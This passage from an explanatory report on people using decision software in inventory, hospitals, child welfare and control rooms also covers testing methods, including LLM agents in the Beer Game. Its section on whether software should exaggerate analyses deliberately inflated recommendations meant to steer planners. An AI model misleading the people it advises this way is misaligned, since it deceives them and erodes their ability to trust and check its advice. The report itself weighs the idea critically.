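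That assumes the planner answers the question as intended, which requires some knowledge of the software. If someone has already entered the promotion in the calendar and the planner adds another 30 for it, the order becomes 177, and expected profit falls by about 19. This is a version of the double counting that Amin and colleagues model. The screen should therefore list what the forecast already includes, in terms a planner can check, such as "promotion starting Monday: included".

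The experiment at the spare-parts chain gives this idea some indirect support. Merchants there raised profit by changing the demand forecast, but the experiment did not test whether asking for an adjustment would have worked better.

### Should the software exaggerate?

If people predictably move only part of the way towards the advice, the software could place the advice further away. Suppose a planner would order 80 without help and always goes halfway to the recommendation. The best order is 117. If the software recommends 117, the planner orders 98.5. To get an order of 117, the software needs to recommend a number a such that

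(80 + a) / 2 = 117, so a = 154.

With the demand from the ordering example, this raises expected weekly profit from 358 to 372, the most anyone could earn without further information.

The obvious objection is that the trick stops working once the planner notices it. Demand would reach 154 only about once in five and a half years, so a planner who compares the advice with actual sales will soon conclude, correctly, that the software recommends far too much. If the planner then moves only a quarter of the way toward the advice, the order falls back to 98.5. The software would then have to recommend 228, an even less plausible figure, to get an order of 117.

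Exaggerated advice can also reduce earnings without anyone losing trust. A new planner who follows it exactly will order 154 and earn 346, which is 26 less than with honest advice. Setting the right amount of exaggeration requires information about each planner's starting point and habits, and the firm loses an honest record of what its best system would have ordered.

Exaggeration also works only on someone who compromises between the advice and their own judgement. Other people either follow the advice or ignore it entirely, and *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) builds its main model around this behaviour. In the simplest version, the person follows a recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they would have done without it. The table compares three planners who would each order 80 without advice. The last planner follows advice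 to order 105 with a probability of 90%, 117 with 50% and 154 with 10%.

| Planner | Profit if advised 105 | Profit if advised 117 | Profit if advised 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes halfway | 346 | 358 | 372 |
| Follows half the time, whatever the advice | 339 | 342 | 329 |
| Follows more often when the advice is close to 80 | 361 | 342 | 315 |

Of these three recommendations, the exaggerated one is best for the first planner, the truthful one for the second and the softened one for the third. A firm that knows only its average adherence cannot tell these planners apart. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider the third planner's behaviour plausible for drug doses, where a doctor may accept a small change more readily than a drastic one.

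### When one decision affects the next

The second planner's adherence is independent of the advice, because the chance of following is the same whatever the software recommends. For a single decision, the expected result is then

θ × result of the advice + (1 - θ) × result of the person's usual choice.

The advice affects only the first part, so the best advice is the decision with the best result, whether θ is 0.9 or 0.2. Low adherence reduces profit but does not change the best advice. The same holds for a series of separate decisions, such as orders for a newspaper that nobody can sell the next day.

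When one decision affects the next, the best recommendation depends on whether the person will follow later advice. Suppose the software recommends a cheaper supplier who takes four weeks to deliver. The switch works if the planner also follows the later advice to order early. A planner who switches but still orders only one week ahead will run out of stock, and would have done better with the old supplier. The software should recommend the switch only if the planner is likely enough to order early.

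Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a small constructed example to show how large this effect can be. Usual practice is worth 0.50, and the recommended plan is worth 0.55 to someone who always follows it. But the plan leads through a situation in which the person's usual choice is disastrous. Someone who follows the advice half the time gets only 0.275, and the plan beats usual practice only for someone who follows it more than 95% of the time.

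Losses are smaller in their simulations of a more ordinary problem, deciding when to repair a machine that wears out in stages. If the operator normally never repairs the machine, advice that assumes full adherence can earn up to 13.3% less than advice that allows for partial adherence, but there is no loss when adherence is at least 88%. If the operator normally repairs the machine once it breaks, the loss is at most about 4%. The loss therefore depends on what people do when they ignore the advice, as well as how often they ignore it.

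Many operational decisions affect later ones. Unsold stock carries over to the next week, and under Zara's rules, a clearance price could not rise again after a cut. If a manager is likely to make a deep cut late in the sale, the best advice for the early weeks may differ from the best advice for a manager who follows every recommendation.

To calculate such advice, a firm needs to know what people usually choose and how often they follow advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when the exact rate is uncertain, planning for the lowest plausible rate protects best against the worst case. Past records give only a partial estimate of the rate, because when the advice matches what the planner would have ordered anyway, nobody can tell whether the planner followed it. The rate may also change as people see how the advice turns out.

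The model's biggest simplification is to treat departures from the advice as unrelated to what the person knows. A planner who overrides the advice because of a sales promotion counts the same as one who overrides it out of habit. Software that plans around both kinds of override alike may get better at handling overrides without learning from the good ones.

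## Scarce capacity, workload and time pressure

While a hospital's bed manager considers one request, other patients wait, and each bed can hold only one patient at a time. Dispatchers of ambulances, repair crews and trains face similar limits, whereas a planner who spends an extra minute on one order rarely harms the others. A recommendation to put a patient in the last intensive-care bed may be right for that patient and still be a mistake if someone sicker arrives an hour later. Advice that improves every decision can also make the service worse if reading it slows the decision-maker down.

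### What one extra minute costs

Suppose one bed manager gets eight requests an hour at random times and spends an average of six minutes on each. That is 48 minutes of work an hour, but requests still queue because several may arrive together and some take much longer than six minutes.

Let W be the average time in hours from a request's arrival to its completion. With eight arrivals an hour, there are on average 8W requests waiting or in progress. A new request has to wait for all of those and then takes a tenth of an hour itself, so

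W = 0.1 × (8W + 1), which gives W = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes.

Now the hospital buys software that recommends a bed, and reading the recommendation adds one minute. Each request takes 7/60 of an hour, so

W = 7/60 × (8W + 1), which gives W = 1.75 hours, or 105 minutes.

The work has grown by a sixth, but the manager's spare time has fallen from 12 minutes an hour to 4, and the manager can clear a backlog only in that time. The table shows the same calculation for other handling times and for a quieter period.

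| Minutes of work per request | Arrival to finish, four requests an hour | Arrival to finish, eight requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 7 | 13 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 7.5 | 15 minutes | The queue keeps growing |

The formula assumes that handling times vary widely. If every request took the same time, the extra minute would raise the total from 18 minutes to 56. The figures are also long-run averages, and a queue takes hours to build up, so a short rush adds less delay than the table suggests.

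Whether better decisions are worth the wait depends on how busy the hospital is. Suppose a poor choice of bed is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay. At eight requests an hour, the advice adds 75 minutes to each request, so it has to prevent a poor choice in about one request in 13 to be worth the delay. At four an hour, it adds about 3 minutes, and preventing one in 320 is enough. The hospital might do well to show the advice at night, when requests are fewer, and hide it during the day.

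### Adding people, or asking less of them

Legros and de Véricourt (2025) study this problem in *Human–AI interaction in congested service systems*. According to the summary in *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a service under time pressure may need extra capacity before it benefits from AI, and sometimes the AI is no longer profitable once that capacity is added. In the example, a second bed manager would cut the time from 105 minutes to about 9, but the hospital would pay two salaries and each manager would be idle for more than half the day.

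Large teams need proportionally less slack. Under a rule from Halfin and Whitt (1981), cited in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), the number of spare staff grows with the square root of the workload. In one version, a service with enough work to occupy 100 people full time needs 110. If advice adds a sixth to the work, the service needs about 128, mostly to do the extra work rather than to provide slack.

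A cheaper remedy is to show the advice only when it is likely to change the decision. If the bed manager read the advice for a quarter of requests, the average time would be about 38 minutes.

Advice can also save time, depending on how people use it. The consultation model distinguishes doctors who quickly confirm the AI's answer from doctors who make their own diagnosis. Quick confirmation shortens the queue, but it removes much of the independent judgement that might catch a mistake.

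Correcting those mistakes can add to the workload. Suppose software drafts each decision and cuts the bed manager's time per decision from six minutes to five, but 15% of cases return with an error that takes ten minutes to fix. At eight decisions an hour, the workload rises from 48 minutes an hour to 8 × 5 + 1.2 × 10 = 52, and the average wait for a first decision rises from 30 minutes to about 45. A hospital that tracked only the minutes spent on each first decision would record an improvement. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* describes a similar risk in medicine, where AI may miss fewer diseases but raise more false alarms, which take up time at later stages.

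Software that passes selected cases to a limited number of reviewers can overload them when it becomes less reliable, because more cases then need a person. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a service in which both the software's reliability and the reviewers' backlog change over time. In their model, the best rule passes on fewer cases as the backlog grows, so the software decides riskier cases itself. Beyond a certain load, no rule can keep the backlog under control, and the firm has to add reviewers or take on less work.

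### Do people decide faster with advice?

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, used a laboratory experiment with roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan, to test how workload affects the use of advice. Participants chose jokes for simulated customers. They saw how each customer had rated four jokes, then picked one of eight others with help from a better algorithm, a worse algorithm or no algorithm. Their pay depended on the customer's rating and on how long the customer waited.

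Snyder and colleagues told participants in the busy version that there would be five rounds of five minutes, with a new customer arriving every eight seconds on average. Anyone who averaged more than eight seconds per customer would fall further and further behind.

People followed the algorithm more when it was better and when customers arrived faster. They made better choices with the better algorithm than with none, and slightly worse choices with the worse one. But having an algorithm sped up service only when the algorithm was good and the workload was high, even though participants would have gained from working faster in every version of the experiment. Many evidently spent the time the advice could have saved on deciding whether to take it.

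With the better algorithm and a heavy workload, participants worked especially quickly in the later rounds, when they increasingly accepted the advice by default. That was reasonable in this game because the algorithm used the same four ratings that they saw. But a bed manager who accepts advice by default could make a worse decision by ignoring something the algorithm doesn't take into account, such as a ward being two nurses short. The experiment can't show whether people under pressure still stop to use such private information, and 25 minutes of recommending jokes is weak evidence about months of shift work.

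### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether busy staff notice bad advice. Call workers on the county's hotline for suspected child abuse or neglect decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each call a risk score from 1 to 20. One statistical model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and another predicts whether the hotline will receive a further call about the child. The call worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child involved. If the removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

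The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some inputs. In some cases, database queries had returned zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with those shown on the screen. Most pairs were equal or close, but some were far apart.

The study covered decisions from January 2015 to December 2017, about 19 months before the tool arrived and 17 months after. It excluded calls without a score, calls the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls involving 27,575 child records.

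The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. The tool could therefore change only which families received a visit. Among calls whose correct score meant they could not be dropped without approval, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Call workers did not follow the wrong scores blindly:

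| Calls after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Screen showed that dropping the call needed approval | 66% |
| Screen showed this, but the correct score did not require it | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Calls that should have been in the highest-risk group were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Workers were much worse at spotting scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores. When capacity is fixed, an unnecessary investigation can take the place of a necessary one.

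The investigators' findings suggest that the workers were responding to real risk. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. The share of all investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% before the tool to 21% after it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool widened differences by race or neighbourhood poverty.

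The workers could catch the errors because they had the call itself and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start later, with a score always on the screen, would do as well. The fault deprived the tool of information that the workers still had, which is close to the best case for human review.

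The study has no randomised comparison, and the correct score is only the tool's own estimate of risk, so a worker who agreed with it did not necessarily make a good decision. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the calls that workers dropped. The recalculation may also overstate how well workers spotted errors, because records sometimes changed after a call, for example when a different adult became the suspected abuser. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the worker would seem to have spotted a risk that was not yet on file. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the fault. They did not test whether workers with the tool did better than a correctly working tool alone, or whether workers caught fewer errors on busy days.

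### Why supervisors react late

The hotline workers judged every call themselves. People who watch software make the decisions are in a weaker position, and the usual explanation is that they lose situation awareness. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, uses a three-level definition of situation awareness: noticing what is going on, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The report cites a meta-analysis that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance.

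An operator in a power-grid control room notices that the load on one line is rising, understands that this is because a neighbouring line is out for repair, and predicts that the line will exceed its limit in ten minutes. If switching power to another route takes five minutes, the operator has five to spare. But suppose software has been balancing the grid all morning and, with the same ten minutes left, sounds an alarm because it has run out of options. If the operator needs six minutes to work out what has happened, the switch will finish a minute too late, even though the operator is just as skilled and chooses the right action.

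The report gives several reasons why supervisors lose track of automated tasks. People are poor at watching for rare events, automated systems often give little feedback about what they are doing, and people who take no part in a task engage with it less. Firms also automate tasks so that staff can do other work, which draws their attention away from the automated task. These effects grow stronger as the software improves, because a supervisor who has repeatedly seen it succeed has less reason to keep checking. One result is what researchers call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves performance when everything works but worsens it when something fails.

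Clearer displays help only once the supervisor is looking at them. Giving people back part of the task improves their awareness, but generally not enough to solve the problem. Regular periods of manual work have improved engagement and preserved skills. Operators also did better when they set the level of automation themselves than when the system set it, but few studies have compared the two, and a very busy operator may have no time to choose.

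The National Academies wrote mainly for the military, and much of their evidence comes from simulated tasks with older automation, but they expected the difficulties to persist with more capable AI. Their advice on fast systems applies well to a firm that changes thousands of prices an hour. Nobody can expect a supervisor to prevent each error, but the supervisor may still be able to switch the system off or change its settings. Errors that do serious damage within seconds need a guardrail, whatever human oversight the law requires.

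A field experiment at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, tested human supervision of an AI customer-service agent. According to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Taobao randomly selected 647 customer-service workers. For 17 days, 345 of them handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised the AI on the chats it was eligible to handle, where they could step in if they saw one going wrong, and handled the rest themselves. Over 680,676 chats, the AI made service faster but did not improve its quality.

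The AI was eligible for fewer than 10% of chats, so the supervisors had plenty of other work. Divided attention could explain why their presence did not raise quality, but the overall result can't separate it from other causes, such as customers already being annoyed when a person took over.

### Control rooms for power, rail and air traffic

Control-room software could relieve time pressure by finding options quickly or warning operators earlier. Much of the published work describes designs and prototypes, which give little evidence about whether they improve operators' decisions. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) set out principles for such an assistant but left building and testing one to later work.

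*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a working version. Software monitors the grid for overloads and failed lines, proposes actions and shows the likely effect of each. After the operator confirms one, the software checks the new state of the grid. The software produces recommendations in less than three seconds, which would leave the operator nearly all of the ten minutes in the overloaded-line example. However, an operator who has lost track of the grid would still need six of those minutes to judge whether the proposal made sense.

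The same work suggests that operators can avoid the rush by planning ahead. Grid operators anticipate most overloads and deal with them in advance, and the software can help them plan for the next day as well as respond to emergencies. An operator who reviews a plan the previous afternoon has time to question it, and starts the shift knowing which lines are likely to cause trouble.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a proposal for power grid software that alerts the operator in advance when it has low confidence in its next action. If the warning in the example came five minutes earlier, the operator who needs six minutes to catch up would have four minutes to spare. But earlier warnings are less certain, and each false alarm takes time from an operator who may have other lines to watch.

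Existing automation differs between the three networks. Swiss Federal Railways already has a control system that monitors trains in real time and suggests new routes, while air traffic control still relies mainly on people, who bear the final responsibility for safety. Adding the same assistant to rail and air traffic control could therefore have different effects. A rail dispatcher may already spend much of a shift supervising software, whereas an air traffic controller who directs the aircraft personally has a greater awareness of the traffic, which the assistant could reduce.

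## Tests before the system touches real operations

A firm can learn a lot about an ordering or pricing system before any of the system's decisions reach a supplier or a customer. It can run the system on past data, build a simulation, have its own staff work in the simulation, and run the system alongside live operations without using its output. Each test costs less than a season of poor sales, but each leaves out something important.

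### What to compare

Every test should cover current practice, the machine alone, and people using the machine. Current practice is included instead of people working without software because most planners already have some. A test that leaves out the people who will use the machine covers an arrangement the firm may never adopt.

All three need to be tested on the same cases, with the same costs and limits. If planners may order up to 500 units and the software only 200, the test partly measures the effect of the software's lower limit.

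### The missing counterfactual

To compare two decisions, a firm needs to know the result of each, but it sees only the result of the one it made. Researchers call the unseen result the counterfactual. How hard it is to estimate depends on the type of decision.

Forecasts are the easy case, because the firm can score the software's number and the planner's against the same demand.

An order is harder to test. If the shop stocked 147 units and sold 130, an order of 117 would have sold out, so the firm can calculate the profit from that order. But if the shop stocked 117 and sold them all, the firm needs a model of demand to estimate how many of 147 it would have sold.

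Prices are the hardest of the three. Suppose a shop bought 60 coats at 8 each and sold them at 20, making 720. The software would have set the price at 15, and the shop would then have had to sell 103 coats to make as much. The records cannot show whether it would have sold 80 or 130. Past sales at 15 are little help if the shop charged 15 only in January clearances, when customers behave differently. A firm mostly has to find out by experiment, as Zalando did.

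*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) deals with a related difficulty, the selective labels problem, in which people's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Suppose a chain's buyers considered 1,000 new products and stocked 300, of which 200 sold well. Software working from the same list would have stocked 400:

| Products the software would have stocked | Number | Sold well |
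|---|---|---|
| Buyers stocked them too | 250 | 180 |
| Buyers turned them down | 150 | Unknown |

On the 250 products with known results, the software's success rate is 72%, compared with the buyers' 67%, but those are only the products that the buyers also liked. Over all 400, the software's rate could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the other 150 would have sold well, to 82.5%, if all of them would have. These records are therefore not enough to determine whether the software or the buyers choose better.

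The paper derives the tightest possible limits of this kind for the machine alone. Its method requires the firm to show people the AI's advice in randomly chosen cases, so the firm can also directly compare people with and without advice. A firm can randomize the advice this way even where the law requires a person to make the final decision.

### Why experience may not settle the question

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, prove that a person who supervises a machine may never find out which of them is better, however long they work together. In their model, the person makes a long series of similar decisions with the machine's advice, such as whether to perform a biopsy. They weigh their own judgement against the machine's and act if action seems likely enough to be needed. They update their belief about whether the machine is better only when they act,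 because a patient who has no biopsy produces no result. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

Stock counts have the same problem. Suppose software flags stock records it judges wrong, and a supervisor decides whether to send someone to count. Of every 100 records, 20 are wrong. The software is good, flagging 90% of wrong records and 10% of correct ones, but the supervisor doesn't know whether it is good or poor. Poor software would flag 75% of wrong records and 20% of correct ones. The table shows what happens if the supervisor follows the software. The weight of evidence from each result is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that result is with good software than with poor software. The table gives the total over all such records.

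| Record | Flagged? | Number per 100 | Weight of evidence for good software | Does anyone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | 18 | +3.3 | Yes |
| Correct | Yes | 8 | -5.5 | Yes |
| Correct | No | 72 | +8.5 | No |
| Wrong | No | 2 | -1.8 | No |

All 100 records favour the conclusion that the software is good, with a total of about +4.4. But the supervisor sees only the 26 counts, which total about -2.3. Most of the evidence in the software's favour comes from the 72 correct records it left alone, which nobody checks.

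The supervisor's trust therefore falls until they go back to choosing for themselves which records to count. They then count some records the software had passed as correct, find that it was often right, and begin to trust it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if action is needed rarely enough, which with these numbers means that fewer than about 30% of records are wrong. If more are wrong, the supervisor eventually learns that the software is good.

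If more than about half of the records are wrong, the supervisor may become permanently convinced that poor software is good, because nobody counts the wrong records the software misses.

These failures depend on the supervisor not accounting for the cases nobody checked. A more careful supervisor might notice that 69% of the flags were correct, whereas poor software would get only 48% right. The model is based on the assumption that people do not reason this way, which the paper does not test. Still, it can explain persistent overriding without assuming that people dislike machines, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) emphasises.

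In this example, the firm can fix the problem with little effort by counting a few randomly chosen records that nobody flagged. It should also be wary of informal pilots in which staff use a system for three months and then say whether they trust it, because their opinion may rest on the 26 records rather than the 100.

### Four tests and their blind spots

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
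|---|---|---|---|
| Replay test | Past sales, stock, prices and deliveries | The decisions the system would have made | How people would have used them, or results missing from the records |
| Simulation | A model of demand, deliveries and costs | The results of each arrangement over many runs | Effects of anything the model leaves out |
| People working in the simulation | The same model, with staff and advice | What people do with the advice, and how well they do | Behaviour over months with real stakes |
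| Shadow mode | Live data | Recommendations that nobody carries out | The consequences of carrying them out |

The order makes sense because each test costs more than the one before and can find faults the earlier ones miss. A firm that finds a fault should still return to the earlier tests. For example, if the firm learns in shadow mode that deliveries are often late, it should add late deliveries to the simulation.

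### A replay that gives the wrong answer

A replay test runs the system on past data to see what it would have decided. It covers years of history in hours and is good at exposing crude errors, such as an order for minus 40 units. Errors or gaps in the records make its results less reliable.

In the ordering example, average demand is 100 and the best order is 117. Suppose the planner ordered 100 every week for two years. The product sold out in about half of those weeks, and in those weeks the till recorded sales of 100, however many customers wanted it. The firm now replays the two years, treating recorded sales as demand.

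| Weekly order | Average profit in the replay | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 360 | 360 |
| 117 | 343 | 372 |

In the replay, the software's order looks 17 worse than the planner's when it is really 12 better. No week in the records has sales above 100, so every unit ordered beyond that counts as a leftover. An order of 100 would score best in the replay simply because that is what the planner used to order.

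Leaving out the weeks that sold out makes the estimate worse, because only the weeks with low demand remain, and their average is 84. It is better to treat each sell-out as demand of at least 100 and estimate how much higher it was. If demand follows a bell curve, the firm can infer the upper half from the lower half, but it has no data above 100 to check that assumption. The time of each sell-out also helps, since a product that runs out on Wednesday probably had more demand than one that runs out on Saturday evening.

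Baek and colleagues avoid the problem in their benchmark by revealing all demand, so a firm should not expect the same scores from software that has to learn from till records.

Replays can also give the software too much information. Suppose someone entered a promotion in the calendar on Tuesday, a day after it began. A replay that uses the current calendar will include the promotion in Monday's forecast, and the software will order 147 instead of the 117 it would have ordered on the real Monday. The firm therefore needs the data as they stood at each decision, which many databases do not keep.

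### Old decisions are not decisions with advice

The most common mistake in testing a team this way is to replay people's old decisions as if advice would not have changed them. The records contain only what planners ordered without the new software, so testers cannot tell from them what the same planners would have ordered after seeing its recommendation.

The ordering example shows how much this matters. The planner used to order 100 in the nine ordinary weeks and 130 in the promotion week, and the software recommends 117 every time. To estimate what the two would earn together, a tester has to assume something about the planner's response:

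| What the tester assumes the planner would do | Expected profit over ten weeks |
|---|---|
| Place the same orders as before | 3,721 |
| Always go halfway to the recommendation | 3,792 |
| Accept every recommendation | 3,800 |
| Always pick the better of the two orders | 3,828 |
| Override only for the promotion, and order 147 | 3,840 |

The software alone earns 3,800. Compared with that, the planner costs the firm 79, makes no difference or adds 40, depending on the assumption. The records fit all five assumptions equally well. Assuming that the planner always picks the better order is especially generous to the planner, because the tester knows how each week turned out and the planner would not.

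Old overrides can be a poor guide to how planners would adjust a new system's forecasts, even when the planners already had software. Suppose the old formula forecast 20 units too few every December and planners routinely added 20. If the new system has learned the December pattern, adding the old 20 to its forecasts makes the planners look incompetent, although they would probably have stopped making that adjustment once they saw the better forecast.

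A replay can still help a firm plan a test with people. It shows where the new system would have departed most from past practice, and those cases are good ones to give planners in the test.

### Simulation, and why one run is not enough

A simulation can show what would have happened under a different arrangement of people and machines. The firm builds a model of demand, deliveries and costs, then runs the same year under each arrangement, with the same customers arriving in the same weeks. The results are exact for the model but may not hold for the firm itself. The National Academies accept simulation for some tests of people working with AI, but warn that a test without real-world uncertainty misses a critical element.

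LLMs add a further complication because the same model can make different decisions in the same situation. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Beer Game, a training exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take time. Human players tend to overreact to a small rise in demand, and the swings in orders grow from the retailer to the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

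The researchers gave each of the four roles to an LLM agent and compared the total cost of stock and late orders with the total for teams drawn from more than 100 students. The best set-up had costs up to 67% lower than the student teams. But in identical runs without shared information, the standard deviation of costs ranged from 13% to 46% of the average, depending on the model.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) examined this variation more closely in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. They ran each system 30 times, with each run covering 25 weeks. Customers wanted four units a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Only the agents' decisions differed between runs.

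| Agents in all four roles | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

With GPT-5 mini placing the orders, costs averaged a third less than with the student teams, but its worst run cost more than twice its average. Orders varied little at the retailer and much more at the distributor and the factory, and the variation grew over time. It persisted when customers wanted exactly four units every week, so changes in demand could not have caused it. Long and colleagues call this growing instability "agent bullwhip".

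Majority voting did not help. The researchers asked the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and used the most common answer, but the runs still differed widely. They conclude that the agents lacked a stable ordering rule, and that asking again mostly repeated mistakes such as ignoring stock already on its way. Two other remedies worked. Extra training on simulated supply chains, with feedback on costs from all four roles, cut both the average cost and its spread for Qwen-3 4B. A fixed budget that stopped panic orders lowered costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.

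For a firm that plans its own test, the variation determines how many runs it needs. If c is the standard deviation as a share of the average cost and d is the difference in cost that the firm wants to detect, then, for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level,

runs of each system ≈ 16 × (c / d)².

Detecting a 10% difference in average performance between two systems takes about 324 runs of each when the standard deviation is 45% of the mean, and about 27 when it is 13%. Detecting rare disasters takes even more runs. If one run in 50 goes badly wrong, a 30-run test has a 55% chance of missing the problem.

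The cost savings are weaker evidence than the variation. The LLM agents beat students at a game that people are known to play badly, which does not show that the agents would beat a good ordering formula. The experiments replaced people with agents, so they don't test how people perform when using agents' advice. All three models are also old by late 2026. Newer ones may give more consistent results, which a firm can check by running them repeatedly. The 2025 article sensibly advises firms to try agents in a digital twin, a simulation of their own supply chain, rather than rely on results from a game.

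The test should also give the agents exactly the information they will have in use. Showing them current customer demand lowered costs for every model. When Long and colleagues added five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, the more capable models did worse than with current demand alone.

### Putting people into the simulation

Testers can learn what planners will do with advice only by giving them some. In a simulation, planners can make mistakes without causing real shortages. Baek and colleagues ran this kind of test in their classroom game and calculated a minimum for the share of people who gained.

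A Dutch experiment shows how easily such a test can mislead. Van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan (2024), in *Report on 'Bringing Algorithms to Practice'*, built a game in which players supply phones to the Netherlands and Germany, and game computers to the Netherlands. In each of ten rounds, a player has six tokens to spend on parts or finished products, assembles the parts that have arrived and can ship phones to Germany. The player learns what customers wanted only after making these decisions.

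A neural network, trained by trial and error in the same game, offered a complete plan for every round. In an earlier trial with the same sequence of demand, it had outperformed about 50 people. Players could apply its plan with one click or change any part of it.

*Trust in AI Recommendations in Supply Chain Planning*, by Spiliotopoulou, van Jaarsveld and Tan, reports a main experiment in which 150 university students each played three games. They earned about 21 euros on average, depending on performance. One group never had the advice, and the other three had it in the second game, the third, or both. The table compares average scores for two of the four groups.

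| Group | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had advice (34 people) | 22.6 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Had advice in games 2 and 3 (39 people) | 23.1 | 26.2 | 25.6 |

In the second game, the players with advice scored significantly higher, by 1.4 points. By the third game, the players without advice had almost caught up. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues conclude that the tool helped only less experienced players. A firm that tests a system on beginners for one afternoon could therefore buy it for a benefit that disappears within days.

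Even the benefit for beginners is uncertain. Another group of 39 also had the advice for the first time in game 2, and its scores were not significantly higher than those of players without it. Demand differed between groups and games, so some players had more customers to serve. Measured as a share of demand, scores in game 2 were higher with advice, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059).

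Players used the plan unchanged in 49.7% of rounds. They changed the order for electronic parts most often, about a quarter of the time. Larger changes were associated with lower scores. This is unsurprising because the network was trained on this exact game and the players had no private information. Customer demand was a random number from one to six, so players could not, for example, know that a promotion was about to raise it. The experiment could therefore show the harm overrides do, but very little of their benefit.

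For a fairer test, a firm should give some players information that the software lacks, such as a note about a promotion, and include some notes that turn out to be wrong. Everyone should face the same demand, and the test should last long enough for people to learn. The firm should also compare each player's score with what that player would have scored by following every recommendation, a comparison that Spiliotopoulou and colleagues list as a next step. Nobody can observe that second score in live operations, but a simulation can compute it in a few seconds.

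The participants should be the people who will use the system, including the sceptics. Volunteers from head office may be more patient with it than a store manager who has a delivery waiting. Even real planners may put in less effort during a game, or take risks they would avoid at work.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system runs on live data and the firm records its decisions without acting on them. This reveals faults that tests on tidy historical data miss. For example, if orders go out at six in the morning and the sales figures arrive at seven, the software is using figures a day older than anyone assumed. The test may also show that the software takes 20 minutes for a calculation that has to finish in five.

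Testing in the real setting matters because a system that is accurate elsewhere may still fail there. The National Academies describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The problems came from the clinics' working conditions, and the developers discovered them only on site.

Shadow mode has a less obvious weakness when one decision affects the next. Suppose the software would have ordered far too much on Monday, but the planner ordered a sensible amount. On Tuesday, the software starts from the stock the planner's order left, not from the excess its own order would have created. The same correction happens every day, so errors that build up, like those in the Beer Game, never appear. The firm can keep a separate record of what its stock would be if the software's orders had arrived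 and sold, but that is a simulation again and needs a model of demand.

Shadow mode also cannot show how planners would respond to the recommendations if they never see them. In one variation, planners write down their order, look at the recommendation and then write down what they would order now. The original order still goes to the supplier. This produces the paired record that a firm needs to estimate information overlap, and shows which recommendations change planners' minds. It takes extra time, but a sample of products is enough. Planners who know that their second answer won't affect the order may agree with the software too readily.

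### Stress cases

Ordinary weeks can make a fragile system look good. The National Academies recommend testing people and AI together at and beyond the limits of what the AI can handle, and they find few established methods for doing so. An ordering system needs at least these four cases:

| Stress case | How to create it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Demand shift | Raise average demand from 100 to 140 and leave it there | Weeks until orders catch up |
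| Lost order | Let a delivery disappear while the records still show it as on its way | Days until someone orders again |
| Bad data | Replace some sales with zeros, or enter cases as single units | Share of bad orders that go out |
| System outage | Turn the software off without warning | Time and cost until orders are back to normal |

Each test case needs a harmless counterpart that looks the same at first. In the demand-shift case, software that keeps ordering 117 earns about 462 in a week when the best order would earn 532, a loss of 70. But if the jump to 140 was a single unusual week, software that reacts immediately orders 157 for an ordinary week and loses 29. A test needs both cases because using only real shifts would favor software that overreacts to every brief change, while using only brief changes would favor software that never reacts.

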